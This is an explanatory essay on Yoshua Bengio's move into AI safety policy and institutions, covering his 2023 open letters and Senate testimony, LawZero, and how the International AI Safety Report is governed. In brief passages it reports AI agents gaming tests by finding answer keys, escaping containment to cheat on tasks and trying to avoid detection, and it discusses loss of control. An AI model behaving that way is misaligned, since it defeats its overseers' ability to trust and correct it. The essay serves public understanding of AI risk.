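# Yoshua Bengio's move from public warnings about AI to building AI safety institutions, 2023 to 2026

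## Bengio, the field of AI safety and the question of lasting influence

Yoshua Bengio, born in Paris in 1964, is a Canadian computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots and image generators. For most of his career he worked on making AI systems more capable. In 2023 he began to warn publicly that such systems could do catastrophic harm, and he has since spent much of his time on efforts to prevent it: an international scientific report, a European code of practice, a nonprofit laboratory called LawZero and a United Nations panel. This work belongs to AI safety, the research and policy field that tries to prevent serious harm from the misuse of AI systems, their malfunction or a loss of human control over them.

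The field of AI safety is older than Bengio's interest in it. After 2023, governments began to commission reports on it, pay for it and write parts of it into law. It is less clear why they did so, whether the change will last, and how much of this they would have done without him.

### Deep learning and the Turing Award

Bengio received his doctorate from McGill University in Montreal in 1991 and joined the Université de Montréal in 1993, after postdoctoral work at MIT and AT&T Bell Laboratories. He studied neural networks, programs in which layers of simple computing elements influence one another through connections of differing strength, called weights. A learning algorithm adjusts the weights over many examples until the network reliably labels a photograph of a cat as "cat", so nobody writes out the rules the program follows. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

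For a long time, most of the field thought this method was a dead end. In the early 2000s, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and Yann LeCun of New York University were among a small group that kept working on it, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio is awarded the 'the Nobel Prize of computing'*. Powerful graphics processors and very large datasets then made the method work, and it became the field's dominant approach. The Association for Computing Machinery gave the three men its 2018 Turing Award, a $1 million prize that people in computing compare to a Nobel.

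The association singled out three strands of Bengio's work. In the 1990s he combined neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences, and AT&T and NCR used these ideas in a system for reading handwritten cheques. In 2000 he introduced high-dimensional word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers so that words with similar uses get similar lists. His group later added a form of "attention", which lets a translation program weigh how much each word of the original matters for each word it produces. In 2014 he, his student Ian Goodfellow and others developed generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. Attention in particular became a main component of the chatbots that followed ChatGPT in 2022, so the systems Bengio now warns about are based partly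 on his own research.

Those papers have made him, by one count, the most cited living scientist in any discipline. Mila's *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million* (2025) bases its claim on Google Scholar citations. Scientific American's *'Godfather of AI' Breaks Major Science Research Record* goes further and describes him as the first person ever to reach a million. The figure needs some discounting, because Google Scholar counts citations in books and in preprints posted anywhere online, and other databases often give lower totals. Alberto Martín Martín, an information scientist at the University of Granada, told *Nature*, which first published the Scientific American article, that Bengio's record was "clearly outstanding" but that raw counts are "crude metrics". Machine learning is also an enormous field, with eight of the ten most cited papers of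 this century. Still, critics could not dismiss Bengio's warnings by calling him an outsider.

### A builder of institutions before 2023

Bengio already had long experience building organisations. The most important is Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, which began in 1993 as his university laboratory. In 2017 it expanded into a collaboration between the Université de Montréal and McGill, and became one of three institutes at the centre of Canada's national AI strategy. It became a nonprofit in 2018. Mila says it has a community of more than 1,400 people and is the largest academic centre for deep learning in the world.

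*Main titles and distinctions* on Bengio's website records that he co-founded ICLR, now one of the main conferences in machine learning, and led the application for a federal grant of 93.6 million Canadian dollars, the largest his university had ever received. He was the founding scientific director of IVADO, a Montreal research consortium. From 2014 he co-directed a programme of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research that had funded early deep learning work when few others would. Not everything he helped to start has lasted. Element AI, a company he co-founded in 2016, sold its operations to ServiceNow four years later.

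Bengio was also involved in public policy before 2023, though his part in it is easy to overstate. The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI, a set of ethical principles, appeared in draft in November 2017 and in a fuller version in December 2018, after consultation with citizens and experts. Bengio sat on its steering committee and helped to open the launch event. According to CIRANO, a Montreal research centre, the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac initiated the project, and Dilhac, Abrassart and Voarino (2018) wrote up the result in *Report of the Montréal Declaration for a responsible development of artificial intelligence*. In May 2019 the Government of Canada (2019) made Bengio co-chair of its new Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, together with Foteini Agrafioti, chief science officer of the Royal Bank of Canada. The post carried no decision-making power,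 since the council's role under the Government of Canada's *Terms of Reference of the Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence* is to advise the minister on how to develop and adopt AI for the social and economic benefit of Canadians.

Nearly all of this was meant to advance AI and spread its benefits fairly, not to prevent a catastrophe. LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, a short biography, dates the change to 2023, when he decided to devote the rest of his career to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. He remained scientific director of Mila until March 2025. In the announcement by Mila (2025), he explained that his safety research took up a great deal of time and was hard to combine with running an institute. The same week, he moved to an advisory role at IVADO. IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) explains that this move was also meant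 to free time for safety research and global AI policy.

### What AI safety is about

The cheque reader of the 1990s did one job, while the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can write software, translate, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry. This breadth makes them hard to check. A bank can test a cheque reader on a large sample of cheques, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list in advance everything people will ask of it, and some requests will be malicious.

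An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions on its own. Someone gives it a task, and it plans a step, runs some code or opens a website, looks at the result and goes on to the next step, possibly for hours. Unlike a chatbot, whose bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, an agent may carry out a mistake before anyone has read its output.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without malice or carelessness, because training rewards whatever earns a high score, and the score is only a stand-in for what the developers want. For example, a system may learn to pass tests by finding the answer key. Bengio described real cases of this kind to the UN Security Council in September 2026. In his account, agents broke out of their containment to cheat on the tasks they had been set, and tried to avoid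 detection.

Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The worry is about a misaligned system with enough skill and access to computers to get around people who want to switch it off, unlike a misaligned chatbot, which its owner can switch off. Specialists disagree about how likely this is. The UN panel that Bengio co-chairs concluded in its first report, in July 2026, that few methods exist for controlling highly autonomous systems, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

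AI safety covers more than loss of control. The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired, divided the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, according to Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025). Malicious use includes cyberattacks and biological weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability, bias and loss of control. Systemic risks include job losses, privacy harms and environmental damage, which many people would consider matters of economic or social policy. A government can therefore support "AI safety" with little interest in loss of control, the danger that worries Bengio most.

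### His roles from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Body | Who commissioned or created it | What Bengio decides there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UN Scientific Advisory Board on breakthroughs in science and technology | United Nations | Nothing alone; he advises as one member |
| November 2023 | International AI Safety Report ("the Report") | UK government | As chair, he leads the writing; experts nominated by governments comment on drafts but do not control the text |
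| 2024 to 2025 | Code of practice for general-purpose AI | European Commission | He drafts text together with other independent experts |
| February 2025 | Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group | Government of Canada | He chairs the group, which advises the government and the Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| June 2025 | LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory in Montreal | Bengio | As scientific director he leads the research; he shares the presidency |
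| February 2026 | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ("the UN panel") | UN General Assembly | He co-chairs 40 experts with the journalist Maria Ressa; the panel assesses evidence and makes no rules |

LawZero is the only organisation whose own research Bengio directs. In his other posts he shapes a text or gives advice, and others decide what to do with it. The British arrangement gives him more freedom than most, because under the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) the Expert Advisory Panel, with nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, advises the chair. The same rules require the Report to state where experts disagree and allow dissenters to have their views noted.

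His role in Canada has also changed. His own list of titles still includes co-chair of the 2019 council, but the Government of Canada's *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group* lists him as chair of the newer group and an ordinary member of the council.

### Three explanations of the same change

If governments and researchers do take AI safety more seriously than they did in 2022, one explanation is that famous scientists made it respectable. When the people who talked about AI catastrophe were mostly outsiders, a researcher or minister who joined them risked looking foolish. That risk fell once Turing Award winners were saying the same thing in open letters and before the US Senate. This explanation fits the timing well, but it doesn't easily account for LeCun, who won the same prize for the same body of work and, as Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar*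 (2025) notes, disparages the fear that Bengio and Hinton share. If prestige were enough to settle the matter, his should count against theirs. The explanation can therefore hold only in a weaker form, in which the warnings made the subject acceptable to discuss but did not show that the scientists giving them were right.

Another explanation is that lasting influence comes from institutions. A warning fades unless somebody repeats it, and journalists lose interest in repetition. An organisation with a secretariat, a budget and a publication date keeps producing work even when no journalist is asking for it. On this view, the letters of 2023 would have had little lasting effect if nobody had turned the alarm into mandates. But the two causes are hard to separate. The British government commissioned the Report at the height of public alarm and chose a Turing Award winner to chair it, so whatever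 the Report achieved may owe something to the warnings and to his fame.

The remaining explanation is that both of these stories credit individuals with collective work. The first full Report drew on 96 international experts. The Montréal Declaration, which people readily associate with Bengio, had other authors. He shared the Turing Award with two other people, and remarked at the time that this was entirely appropriate in a community with a culture of sharing. Rapid progress in AI would presumably have alarmed governments whoever was speaking, and they could have found another distinguished chair. Yet collective work can still depend on one person. A chair decides what goes into a disputed paragraph, and LawZero is hard to imagine without its founder.

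These explanations could all be true. Fame could have brought Bengio his posts, the posts could have made the change last, and hundreds of other people could have done most of the work. But the explanations differ on what would be lost without each factor. If support for AI safety depends mainly on the warnings, it should fall as media coverage declines, even where there is an institution to sustain it. If it depends mainly on institutions, it should last only where institutions exist. If Bengio himself mattered, it should be possible to identify particular decisions that another chair or founder would probably have made differently.

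The history of deep learning suggests that the question of Bengio's lasting influence on AI safety may have no clear answer. When he received the Turing Award, Bengio said that the "computer elite" had seemed to frown on his field only a few years before. A few stubborn scientists and a long-term Canadian funding programme helped reverse the field's fortunes, but so did the makers of graphics processors, who had not set out to do so.

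### Standing and durability

The standing of AI safety is how seriously people take the field, in both actions and words. Five kinds of evidence bear on it. Official mandates count when a government or an international body gives someone a defined task. Public money counts once it reaches budgets, because a minister can promise it at a summit without spending anything. Law counts most when it binds companies that would have preferred not to be regulated. Research effort is measured by the number of people and papers devoted to the subject, and the opinion of other AI researchers is measured by surveys. News coverage is excluded because institutions are being compared with it, and counting it as standing would prejudge the comparison.

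Counting mandates that mention AI safety can overstate the field's gains, because those mandates may include other goals. Canada's new Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence will advise on making AI safer, but according to the Government of Canada's *Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence*, it will also advise on speeding up adoption, fostering national champions and building sovereign infrastructure. The council may be a small gain for AI safety.

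A change is durable if it survives a fall in news coverage, a change of government or the departure of the person who began it. A body that survives one of these may not survive the others, and a body that has faced none of them is untested. To count as surviving, a body must still have money and people and still be doing the job it was set up to do.

Mila has already faced the last of the three tests. When Bengio stepped down in March 2025, Laurent Charlin took over temporarily while a committee looked for a permanent successor. In September, Hugo Larochelle, who had been running Google's AI research laboratory in Montreal, became scientific director. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* lists 197 faculty members, 42 of them new that year, and 1,222 student researchers. By these figures, the institute came through well. But the test was fairly easy, because Larochelle is a former student of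 Bengio's, Bengio stayed on as scientific adviser, and Mila was more than thirty years old. The bodies he has led since 2023 have had far less time to become independent of him.

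## 2023: open letters, essays and Senate testimony

Bengio's public campaign began with texts that other people had written. On 29 March 2023, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer*, he co-signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. Its signatories wanted companies to hold back voluntarily. By December he was asking the US Senate for a law that would prevent anyone from fully training a potentially catastrophic system before showing that it was safe. In between, he proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories, almost two years before he founded one.

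### The two letters

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) added that the letter did not ask for an end to AI research or to the use of products already on the market. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), an article for the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio explained that the pause would have given people time to study the risks and governments time to regulate. The letter drew 31,810 signatures, but the companies did not pause.

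Critics thought a pause unworkable, and so did at least one politician who shared Bengio's fears. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired the hearing at which Bengio testified in July. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Blumenthal did not think a pause would happen, because the industry was in a gold rush with few law enforcers around. Bengio did not contest this, and he did not include a pause in the recommendations he brought to Washington. In December, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he gave his own reason to doubt that anyone could have verified the pause. Regulators had little or no view of the chips, data centres and trained models involved. He wanted governments to register and monitor the most advanced systems. This would make a legal limit easier to enforce, but by proposing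 it he effectively conceded the critics' point that the pause the letter called for was unworkable.

The second text was a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released on 30 May. Its signatories held that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They addressed no one in particular and proposed no measures. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to make the most severe risks easier to discuss and to show how many experts took them seriously. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* put the number of signatories at more than 350, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers noted that no Meta executives had signed.

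Company chiefs could sign such a sentence and go on building the systems it warned about. But it may have helped make the subject acceptable. Eight weeks later, Blumenthal spoke about human extinction while chairing a Senate hearing, and said that many experts besides his three witnesses had raised the threat. He was also concerned because people at home in Connecticut kept telling him that AI was "scary", and because an imitation of his own voice had frightened the audience at an earlier hearing.

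### The essays of May and June

Bengio published the essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* on his website on 22 May. He argued that brains are biological machines, so people can in principle build machines that match them, and that digital machines would then surpass brains because they can copy themselves and share what they learn. Such a machine could do catastrophic harm if someone gave it a murderous goal or if it pursued a harmless goal by harmful means, and he argued that nobody yet knew how to rule this out.

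Bengio called for heavy investment in research and in national and international policy, but said little about who should do what. He was more specific about engineering, where he thought developers could build useful and safe systems if they limited the systems' agency. He later built LawZero's research around this idea.

A month later came a list of objections with his answers. Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, began by inviting experts in AI and policy to estimate four probabilities, on the assumption that society and its rules stay much as they are:

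- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if A happens and then B or C, existing defences will protect us.

He then approximated the risk of catastrophe as P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens. Someone who answers 50, 10, 20 and 80 per cent gets a risk of 2.8 per cent. The formula treats B and C as independent, which they probably aren't, since a society careless enough to permit one would be more likely to permit the other. Accounting for that link would lower the total somewhat. The inputs are guesses, and the formula is mainly useful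 for helping two people with very different totals check whether they differ over the technology, human malice or society's defences. It also shows why Bengio cared so much about access. B and C require only that someone on Earth does the damage, so he estimated that cutting the number of people with access a thousandfold would reduce the overall risk by almost as much.

Bengio had once expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but in 2023 he gave a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 20 years. He wanted international organisations, serving no single company or country, to develop the most powerful systems.

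### The Senate hearing of 25 July

Bengio, a Turing Award winner, testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law alongside Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell had spent much of the previous decade on the problem of keeping control over machines more powerful than people. Axios' preview on the morning of the hearing, *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), led with Amodei and referred to Bengio and Russell as "two professors".

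In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio wrote that governments can influence four conditions for major harm: who has access to powerful AI, how misaligned the system is, how much raw intellectual power it has, and what actions it can take. He then made three main recommendations.

Bengio argued that governments should go beyond voluntary guidelines and set mandatory standards, with independent audits and criminal penalties for developing or deploying systems with dangerous capabilities. He thought AI should face more scrutiny than medicines, transport or nuclear power. National regulators would enforce minimum global standards, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that refused to adopt them. He wanted the law to state general objectives and leave the detail to regulations that officials could revise quickly, and he cited Canada's proposed Artificial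 Intelligence and Data Act as a model.

Bengio argued that scientists should publish research on AI safety and governance openly. In his spoken statement, he asked for the world to spend at least as much on protection as it was spending on making AI more capable.

Bengio argued that because no regulation would be perfect, secure laboratories in several countries should prepare defences against rogue AI under multilateral oversight. He preferred that nonprofit and non-governmental bodies do this work, and wanted some of the research classified.

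Bengio also proposed twelve further measures. Some were fairly ordinary, such as labels on AI-generated content, safety documentation before training and deployment, and ethics boards for research that could rapidly advance AI capabilities. Others would have changed the industry by requiring companies and individuals to get licences to work with highly capable systems and to register any advanced model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. He suggested strict requirements for, or bans on, highly advanced systems prone to developing their own goals, and gave reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, as an example. He said in December that companies typically used rewards and penalties to train their frontier models, so a broad ban would have affected the leading products of the day. He also wanted an international treaty and a UN agency comparable to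 the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes.

The senators' questions ranged more widely than his testimony. Blumenthal first asked about threats to the 2024 election. Bengio replied that watermarks on AI-generated content would not be enough, because people could cheaply retrain an openly released model to behave like an online troll. He wanted companies to stop releasing large models openly, and he wanted social media accounts restricted to people who had proved their identity, ideally in person. When Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota asked about a federal law giving individuals control over their name, image and voice, he said he would go further and punish "counterfeiting humans" at least as severely as counterfeiting money.

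Blumenthal also asked whether humans could defend against an out-of-control AI. Bengio thought that good regulation might cut the probability of a rogue AI by a factor of 100, but he did not explain how he got that number, and it is best read as a statement of confidence. He argued that the organisations doing defensive research should not be trying to make money, and that the United States should work with allies in case one of the participating countries stopped being a democracy. When Blumenthal pressed him on who would supervise the laboratories, Bengio suggested starting with the G7 or the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but said basic safety rules would need the UN and an agreement with China.

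Asked about open-source models, Bengio said he had supported open source throughout his career but would make an exception for the small minority of software that could be dangerous. He wanted governments to define what counted as dangerous. Josh Hawley of Missouri, the senior Republican, asked whether AI companies should pay people for their data. Bengio answered that it was not always possible to trace an output to a particular source, but that companies should pay when the output came close to copyrighted work. When Hawley asked each witness for one or two priorities for Congress, Bengio endorsed Russell's call for a national agency and added heavy investment in safety, partly through nonprofits. He later argued that a single agency would give the United States one voice in dealing with other countries.

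It is unclear how much of this changed anyone's mind. Before any witness spoke, Blumenthal said he had concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency. Russell noted that the committee had already discussed licensing, third-party testing and an international body. Bengio is more likely to have influenced Blumenthal's call for research into countermeasures, because it closely resembles a recommendation in Bengio's written testimony, which Blumenthal had read.

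It is also unclear how much Bengio's testimony influenced what followed. *The need for AGI regulation* (Glenn, 2023) noted that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, the day after the hearing, but four companies could hardly have organised it overnight. Before another hearing on 12 September, Blumenthal and Hawley released a non-binding framework for AI legislation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, welcomed it in his testimony, according to America's Newspapers' *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*. President Biden's executive order of 30 October introduced reporting requirements for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power, much as Bengio had suggested. The idea was not his alone, since his testimony linked to a Carnegie Endowment article from earlier in July that had proposed a national registry of large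 models. In December, Bengio called the order an important first step that imposed no controls.

### Present harms and LeCun's dissent

Some people regarded talk of extinction as a distraction from harms AI was already causing, such as biased loan decisions. Bengio responded to this criticism in both essays. He had worked on discrimination himself, and he saw no need to choose between the two concerns because a single regulatory framework centered on human rights could cover every kind of harm. He also counted severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe. His list for the Senate fits this view, since audits and documentation would help against both bias and loss of control.

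Still, it is easier for one law to cover many harms than for a newspaper or a senator to pay attention to them all. The July hearing offers a little evidence in Bengio's favour, because senators still asked about present harms even though all three witnesses had warned of catastrophe. Klobuchar asked about telephone scams, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee about songwriters' livelihoods, and Hawley about Kenyan contractors who had screened violent material for ChatGPT at an average of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour.

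LeCun's dissent was more awkward because he was a fellow laureate. He worked for Meta and publicly disagreed with both letters. By Bengio's account, their views of the technology were similar. Bengio told the Senate that all three laureates thought human-level AI might arrive within a few years to a couple of decades, and that he and LeCun, unlike Hinton, thought current systems still lacked something needed for reasoning. Bengio and LeCun disagreed about how dangerous human-level AI would be.

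In the *Journal of Democracy*, Bengio treated this disagreement as a sign of great uncertainty, and argued that with so much at stake, uncertainty was reason enough to increase research. His argument is a strong case for research but a weaker one for licences and criminal penalties, which would be needlessly burdensome if LeCun turned out to be right. Bengio also wrote that we should consider people's motives, including commercial interests and the pain of accepting that their life's work might do great harm. But his side had commercial interests too, since the heads of three leading AI companies had signed the May statement with him.

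On 12 August, Bengio published *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, in which he tried to explain how colleagues with similar values could disagree so strongly. A BBC headline had claimed that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and he denied ever having said so. He admitted that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore the harmful uses of his own research. He wrote mainly for other AI researchers and asked them to discuss seriously what would happen if they succeeded.

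### The proposed laboratories and what came later

Bengio acknowledged that restricting access creates its own danger. If only a few organisations are allowed to work on the most powerful systems, the people who control them could become too powerful. He therefore devoted much of the *Journal of Democracy* article to the question of who would own the laboratories.

Bengio imagined independent nonprofit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments, whose single mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. They would share discoveries with one another but keep many of them secret from everyone else, so that an attacker could not study the defences. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set their safety standards and perhaps pool computing power and some of the funding.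 A link to the UN would help prevent a few rich countries from keeping the benefits to themselves.

Bengio argued that investors would push a company towards products, and that an AI that cannot act on its own is safer but has fewer commercial uses. A government, he thought, might want a weapon or an economic advantage. He preferred several laboratories because they would try different approaches, and if one lost control of its system or its country became a dictatorship, the others would have AI of similar strength.

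The plan's weakness is that defenders would need extremely capable AI themselves to outsmart a rogue AI. Bengio made this explicit in December, when he called for government-funded "Frontier AI labs" and, in the same document, warned against setting off a race. The plan would also have been enormously expensive. At the July hearing, Russell estimated that start-ups pursuing human-level AI were receiving about $10 billion a month, and said no government agency could match that. Bengio wanted spending on the scale of the space programme but did not say how governments would agree to share the cost.

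| Proposed in 2023 | In place by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Several laboratories across several democracies | Bengio has founded one, LawZero, in Montreal |
| Nonprofit and independent of governments | LawZero is a nonprofit |
| A joint undertaking by democratic governments, which provide most of the money | Bengio launched LawZero himself, without such an agreement |
| Defensive AI more intelligent than any rogue AI | Scientist AI, LawZero's proposed system without goals of its own |
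| An umbrella organisation for the laboratories, linked to the UN | The UN panel assesses evidence and supervises no laboratories |
| A treaty, and a UN agency to standardise safety rules | The UN panel makes no rules |
| Mandatory licences for developers of highly capable AI | A European code of practice, which Bengio helped to draft and which is not a licence |

The change in the AI's purpose matters as much as the reduction from many laboratories to one. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposed using systems that do not pursue goals as monitors and guardrails for agents. This preserves his 2023 idea of limiting agency, and a guardrail should be easier to build than an AI that can defeat every hostile rival. But a guardrail protects people only where a developer installs it, and a criminal who deliberately builds a rogue AI will leave it out. Such a criminal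 was the simplest scenario in Bengio's May 2023 essay and one reason he wanted defensive laboratories.

Bengio could found a nonprofit without waiting for governments to agree, but the parts of his plan that needed their joint money or authority have mostly not been created. In November 2023 the British government chose him to lead an international review of the science, which became his best-known public role. He had not asked for such a job in his Senate testimony or in the *Journal of Democracy*, and it did not involve running a laboratory or give him power to regulate.

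## November 2023 to January 2025: how the International AI Safety Report was commissioned and written

On 1 and 2 November 2023, the British government hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Representatives of governments, including those of the United States and China, attended alongside the heads of leading AI companies. The governments signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

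Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had suggested a global panel of experts for this purpose only the week before the summit. He modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. By the end of the summit, every country there had agreed to nominate experts, as Sunak (2023) announced in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*.

The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) limited the planned report to summarising existing research within a "narrowly defined scope" and identifying priorities for further study. The planned report would make no policy recommendations and had to appear before the next summit, which took place in Seoul in May 2024. Britain would provide the secretariat.

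Britain also chose the chair, although a closing press release from the UK government (2023) announced that the countries had agreed Bengio would lead the work. According to the UK government, its science and technology department commissioned him. The official statement cited his Turing Award and his seat on the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, but did not mention the open letters or his testimony to the US Senate. The government wanted the work done in about six months.

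### Who controls the text

The UK government set out the rules for the report on 1 February 2024 in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). They give the Chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the content, "including wording in the final version". The Expert Advisory Panel only advises him.

Work on an edition starts with defining its scope, on which the Panel comments. Bengio then appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, with the secretariat helping him recruit. The writers draft their sections. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which gives the fullest account of the later stages, outside specialists review early drafts, and a consolidated draft then goes to the Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers and Bengio incorporate comments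 where they think it appropriate.

The Panel must meet at least twice for each edition, with Bengio as chair. The secretariat collects the members' comments and coordinates the resulting edits. If members disagree, Bengio and the secretariat look for consensus, and Bengio decides if they can't find it. The members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree may have their dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix.

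| Who | Part in the work | Power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Chair (Bengio) | Sets the scope, appoints writers and senior advisers, oversees the drafting | Final decision on everything, including wording |
| Writing group | Drafts the sections and revises them after review | Writes the text, subject to the Chair |
| Senior advisers | Prominent researchers whom the Chair appoints | Comment only |
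| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of governments, the UN, the EU and, from the first full edition, the OECD | Comment, and may have dissent printed; no veto |
| Companies, civil society and outside specialists | Review drafts | Comment only |
| Secretariat | Recruits, collects comments, coordinates edits | Advises the Chair; no decision of its own |

Each edition includes a statement that the independent experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content, collectively and under the Chair's leadership. This accurately describes their freedom from governments, but the rules let Bengio, as Chair, overrule any of them. The editions also carry a disclaimer that they do not represent his views, although he has "ultimate responsibility" for them. His role is roughly to decide how to present everyone else's views while leaving out his own.

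The nominees have varied professional backgrounds. According to the UK government's list, as updated in July 2025, Brazil, Chile, China and India had nominated academics, and Canada had nominated its chief science adviser. Japan had nominated Sony's chief technology officer, Türkiye the official in charge of EU and foreign relations at its industry ministry, and the United States a deputy general counsel from the Department of Commerce. The members' duties include promoting the findings in their own countries, which probably suited some of them better than reviewing the evidence on machine deception.

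### The climate panel as a model

The UK government presented its rules as inspired by best practice in bodies such as the IPCC. It borrowed the broad international panel and the neutrality on policy, but not the line-by-line government approval that gives IPCC summaries their political weight. Governments approve the IPCC's Summary for Policymakers together with some of the scientists who wrote the underlying assessment. Geden (2025), writing for the German research institute SWP, calls the result an official, consensus-based view of climate change that governments seldom question later in UN negotiations.

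Requiring governments to approve a report's text takes time and lets any of them hold out for weaker wording. An AI report that took years to complete would describe systems no longer in use. Several countries at Bletchley had large AI industries or strong views on what outsiders should write about them. Britain's rules for the report did not let any of the countries delete a paragraph.

Governments that nominated experts did not commit themselves to anything and could ignore the findings. The United States had a nominee for both early editions but none in 2026, and it did not have to repudiate any of the text because it had not approved any.

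The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a middle course for a UN panel. To secure political buy-in, an advisory council would approve the final text and could amend the scientists' wording by a two-thirds vote. This would stop one country from blocking a sentence, but a large enough majority could still rewrite a finding that the scientists believed to be correct. For a subject that changes within months, the British arrangement seems the better way to get an honest text quickly, though it is a worse way to get governments to act on it.

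The report's neutrality on policy involves a similar trade-off. It meant that governments that disagree about regulation could all send nominees, and that Bengio, who had asked the US Senate for licences and criminal penalties, could chair the work without appearing to promote his own proposals. But ministers who read the long report on risk still need advice from someone else on what to do.

### The interim edition of May 2024

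Bengio presented the interim edition at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024. It had 75 contributors and 40 pages of references. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio counted 32 nominees and 26 senior advisers among the contributors.

The International AI Safety Report's main finding was that nobody knew how AI would develop. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. The report described harms that were already happening, such as scams, deepfakes and biased decisions, and others that might follow, including mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control over AI. It found technical methods for reducing many of these risks, but none that gave a quantitative guarantee of safety, and researchers could not properly explain why a model produced a particular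 answer.

In a closing note in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) explained that he had excluded companies to avoid conflicts of interest and had taken comments from only a few civil society organisations. He acknowledged that this left out the firms behind most recent advances, which also do research on risk, and he invited both companies and civil society organisations to send evidence for the next edition.

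The interim edition has an appendix headed "Differing views", and both entries came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. He thought the tone "excessively negative". He feared that the language would make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, even though the writers said the future of AI was not predetermined, and that policymakers would then take less notice. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and to include regulatory remedies as well as technical ones. He asked for a discussion of human rights assessments too, which he considered a significant omission.

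Nobody else used the appendix to dissent, which is mild evidence of agreement. Nominees of China and the United States had seen the same draft, and neither recorded an objection. But they had little time, and printing a dissent is a rather public step for an official to take over a document that does not bind their government.

The report goes beyond description in its conclusion, which comes close to a mild recommendation by stating that "the precautionary principle implies an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks. Ministers could not edit the text, but the UK government's press release went further, saying that the research showed what AI could do if governments failed to deepen their collaboration on AI safety.

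### The first full edition of January 2025

Britain's government changed between the two editions, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the new Labour cabinet, kept the project going. The UK government published the first full edition on 29 January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris. It had 96 contributors, and the OECD now nominated experts too. Nineteen civil society organisations commented on drafts, as did 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. OpenAI was not among them, though it reviewed the 2026 edition. The report marks references from AI companies with an asterisk so that readers can allow for commercial interest.

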